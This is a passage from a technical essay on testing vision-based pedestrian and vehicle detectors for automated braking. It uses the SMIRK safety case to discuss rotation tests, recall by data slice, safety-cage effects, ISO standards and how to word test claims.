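None of the five tasks included rotation. Suppose someone testing a motorway system varies a vehicle's position (upright, left side, right side or roof), its distance and the light, with four levels of each. Of the 64 combinations, 37 change at most two things from the ordinary case. The other 27 show an overturned vehicle at an unusual distance in unusual light, where the system is most likely to miss it. Predicting the results of these 27 tests instead of running them would save little work and risk a lot.

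### Training on the tested change

When a test reveals a failure, developers usually add similar images to the training set. The detector may then pass the test without becoming more reliable in general. Geirhos and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained image classifiers on distorted pictures. The classifiers became better than people at the distortion they were trained on but did very badly on others. For example, training on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, did not make them robust to uniform noise, which changes every pixel's brightness by a random amount.

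Zhang and colleagues found a similar limit when they repaired errors. They sorted a network's errors into groups with similar features and retrained the network on 85% of one group. Accuracy rose by 67 to 87 percentage points on the rest of that group, depending on the data, but by only 16 to 32 points on other groups. They checked only three groups for each kind of data, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the difference was large every time.

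Retesting should include objects and changes that the developers did not add to the training set. If they trained on cars turned by 90 and 180 degrees, for example, the tester can add cars at 135 degrees. It also helps if a separate team withholds some of the test images from the developers and reports only the scores. Once developers have used a failure on an image to decide what training data to collect, a later pass on that image is weaker evidence.

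### When the network changes

Shu and colleagues argued that a fixed test set cannot suit every network, because different networks have different weaknesses. A suite written for YOLOv5, for example, does not fully suit YOLO26.

A tester can keep the suite up to date by recording, for each test, the component that prompted it and the requirement it checks. When a component is removed, the tester can then delete the tests that only checked that component and keep those that still check a requirement, such as the test with overturned vehicles.

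This approach still produces a fixed suite for each version. Repeating an automatic search on every new network can show whether the weaknesses have changed, while the fixed tests allow a fair comparison with the previous network.

### Detection errors and braking errors

A detector can fail a test when the system would still do the right thing, and it can pass when the system would do the wrong thing. SMIRK, an open-source emergency-braking system that runs only in a driving simulator, provides examples of both. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents its safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

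SMIRK decides whether to brake as follows:

1. A radar finds an object and calculates the time to a collision.
2. If this is less than four seconds, the camera image goes to YOLOv5s, a small detector with about 7.5 million weights. Borg and colleagues trained it on simulated pedestrians and did not modify its architecture.
3. If the detector reports a pedestrian, a "safety cage" checks whether the picture resembles the training images.
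4. If it does, the car brakes with full force.

Borg and colleagues counted a detection as correct if its IoU with the true box was at least 0.5. In one picture, the detector found a pedestrian but drew a box much smaller than the true one, giving an IoU of 0.3. The true box was itself questionable, because a single pixel below the pedestrian's arm had probably made it so large. In another picture, the detector's box was too big and the IoU was 0.4. Both counted as false detections, although braking would have been right if the person had been in the car's path. Most of the false detections remaining in the final test were of this kind and involved distant children only a few pixels tall.

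The opposite happened when Borg and colleagues ran 25 driving scenarios with a pedestrian on a collision course. The car began to brake at the first possible moment in all of them, but it still hit the pedestrian in two. A better detector would not have prevented either collision. In one, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards the car, which was travelling at 16 metres per second and barely slowed down. In the other, the pedestrian started 15 metres away, and the car slowed from 11 to 3.1 metres per second before the impact.

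The safety cage changed the results without any change to the detector. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and rebuilds it, and rejects pictures that the autoencoder rebuilds badly. SMIRK needs the cage because training on images that included cylinders did not fully teach the detector to ignore other simple shapes. In the developers' own test, the detector produced 444 false detections within 80 metres, nearly all of them cones and spheres. The cage rejected every such shape, but in the final test it increased missed pedestrians within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927.

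Developers therefore need to run the most important architecture-motivated tests on the whole system as well as on the detector. In a test with an overturned car, they should record whether the detector found the car, whether a later component rejected the detection and whether the vehicle stopped in time.

### Slices of the test data

SMIRK's final test had some of the safeguards that a rotation test needs. Engineers from a separate company ran it, using three simulated figures that were not in the training images. They also reported the results for eight slices, or subsets, of the data. Borg and colleagues had chosen the slices partly by analysing the technology and partly to check for unfairness. The table shows recall for six of them and for the whole set:

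| Slice | Images | Detector alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 208,884 | 97.9% | 96.5% |
| Closer than 50 metres | 92,028 | 99.8% | 96.6% |
| 50 metres or farther | 65,330 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| At the edge of the image | 1,031 | 84.0% | 78.1% |
| Men | 69,292 | 99.9% | 96.2% |
| Women | 69,291 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Children | 69,301 | 93.9% | 93.6% |

The weakest slice contains pedestrians whose box touches the edge of the image as they enter or leave the camera's view. It makes up only 0.5% of the images, so it barely affects the overall figure. The detector missed 165 of these pedestrians, the same number it missed within 50 metres, which suggests that nearly all the close misses were at the edge.

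Low recall on pedestrians at the edge of the image does not show why the detector missed them. Part of the body may have been outside the picture, or the zero padding at the border may have interfered with detection. To tell which, a tester can place fully visible pedestrians a few pixels from the edge. If recall is still low, padding is the more likely cause.

A slice can also contain less variety than its name suggests. The only man in the final test was a construction worker, while the figures in the training data wore casual or business clothes. The cage raised misses in this slice from 54 to 2,600, perhaps because his clothes were unfamiliar. The result suggests a problem with construction workers but is weak evidence about men in general.

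Whether SMIRK passes one of its requirements depends on which limit applies. The written requirement is that in 99% of five-image sequences, the system misses a pedestrian in at most one image. That allows more misses in 1% of sequences, but the table of results uses a limit of 3%. With the safety cage, the measured figure was 2.3%, which is within the table's limit but above the written one. The detector alone, at 0.13%, meets both.

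### What a rotation test would add to SMIRK

Borg and colleagues limited the pose requirement to upright pedestrians, and every figure in their training and test images is upright, so none of the slices contains a person sitting or lying down. The 25 driving scenarios cover every pair of values for properties such as distance, speed and crossing angle, but pose is not one of them.

A rotation test could use the same simulator and figures. The tester would render each figure lying across the road, lying along the road and sitting, at distances from 10 to 80 metres. Each picture needs a matching picture of the same figure standing in the same place.

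A test that compares standing and lying people also needs to control for size. SMIRK's camera has a focal length of about 900 pixels, so a standing person 1.75 metres tall appears about 32 pixels tall at 50 metres. Lying across the road at the same distance, that person appears about 32 pixels wide but only about 5 tall, and covers roughly half the area. A person standing 70 metres away covers a similar area. If the detector finds the person standing at 70 metres but misses the one lying at 50 metres, small size alone does not explain the miss.

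The safety cage could reject a person lying down even if the detector finds them. Before checking a detection, the cage stretches the contents of the box to the average shape of the pedestrians in the training data. If that shape is twice as tall as it is wide, a box 80 pixels wide and 40 tall becomes 40 wide and 80 tall. The distorted person may look unfamiliar enough for the cage to reject. Once the cage has rejected an object, SMIRK ignores it in all later images, so one rejection at 60 metres would prevent braking even if the person looked clearer at 30 metres. Retraining only the detector on images of people lying down would not fix this.

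Limiting the requirement to upright pedestrians makes it easier to meet, but it means SMIRK does not protect people who have fallen or are sitting on the road. The radar may detect them, but SMIRK does not brake unless the camera confirms a pedestrian. Borg and colleagues assumed that the car would have other assistance systems and that the driver could brake. A safety case that relies on these assumptions should name the system responsible for people on the ground and include evidence that it works.

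### What the standards ask for

A detector that misses a person lying on the road may be working as designed. ISO 26262, the main safety standard for car electronics, deals with malfunctions, so it does not cover this case well. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise because the intended design is not good enough.

As Borg and colleagues summarize the ISO 21448 process, developers start from the requirements and identify risks, their consequences and the conditions that trigger them. If the expected response to a trigger is unacceptable, they must modify the system. Otherwise they verify it against the known hazardous scenarios and validate it by searching for unknown ones, adding any they find to the known list. Developers can therefore use an argument from the architecture to add a scenario such as the overturned car to that list before an accident reveals it.

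Developers then have to show that the remaining risk is acceptable. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) lists several principles for judging this, including that the system should be at least as safe as the one it replaces and that the risk should be as low as reasonably practicable. Developers turn these principles into measurable targets for each class of scenario, which could include a recall target for overturned vehicles.

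This analysis is necessary even when the driver is attentive. Abbaspour and colleagues examined a function that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. Because the driver remained responsible, they put unintended activation in the lowest ISO 26262 category, which carries no special safety requirements. In a separate analysis under ISO 21448, they found that the same event could cause severe injuries and needed further assessment. SMIRK's reliance on the driver deserves similar scrutiny.

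ISO/PAS 8800:2024 adds guidance for AI in road vehicles. Abbaspour and colleagues describe it as a complement to the other two standards, for safety-critical components whose risks come from an AI model's behaviour. According to Pavlitska and colleagues, it addresses poor robustness and poor generalisation, and its recommended measures include redundancy, robustness testing and data augmentation.

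Pavlitska and colleagues also distinguish limitations caused by a network's design from those caused by its data or training, and conclude that existing standards fully cover neither. ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 do not explicitly mention deep neural networks. Developers therefore have to work out for themselves how a component such as convolution connects to a trigger such as an overturned car, and then to a test and a limit.

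### Wording the claim

None of these tests can support a claim as broad as "the detector is robust to rotation", so a tester should state the version tested, the conditions, the measured result, the cases left out and the number of different objects used. SMIRK's final test had more than 200,000 images but only three figures, and even a perfect result on three independent figures would be compatible with failure on up to 63% of others.

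For SMIRK, the published results would support a claim like this:

This version of the detector and safety cage found 96.6% of pedestrians closer than 50 metres in simulated clear daylight on a rural road, with at most one upright pedestrian and no other traffic. It found 78.1% of pedestrians at the edge of the picture. The test images showed three figures that were not in the training images. The car braked in all 25 braking scenarios and avoided 23 collisions. No test included people sitting or lying on the road, so the driver or another system must protect them.

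If SMIRK later passed a rotation test with, for example, 40 new figures, the developers could replace the last sentence:

The complete system's recall was at least 90% for 40 new figures sitting or lying 10 to 50 metres away. The upper 95% confidence limit for the drop in recall compared with standing figures was 5 percentage points. The tests did not include darkness, rain or figures partly hidden by other objects.
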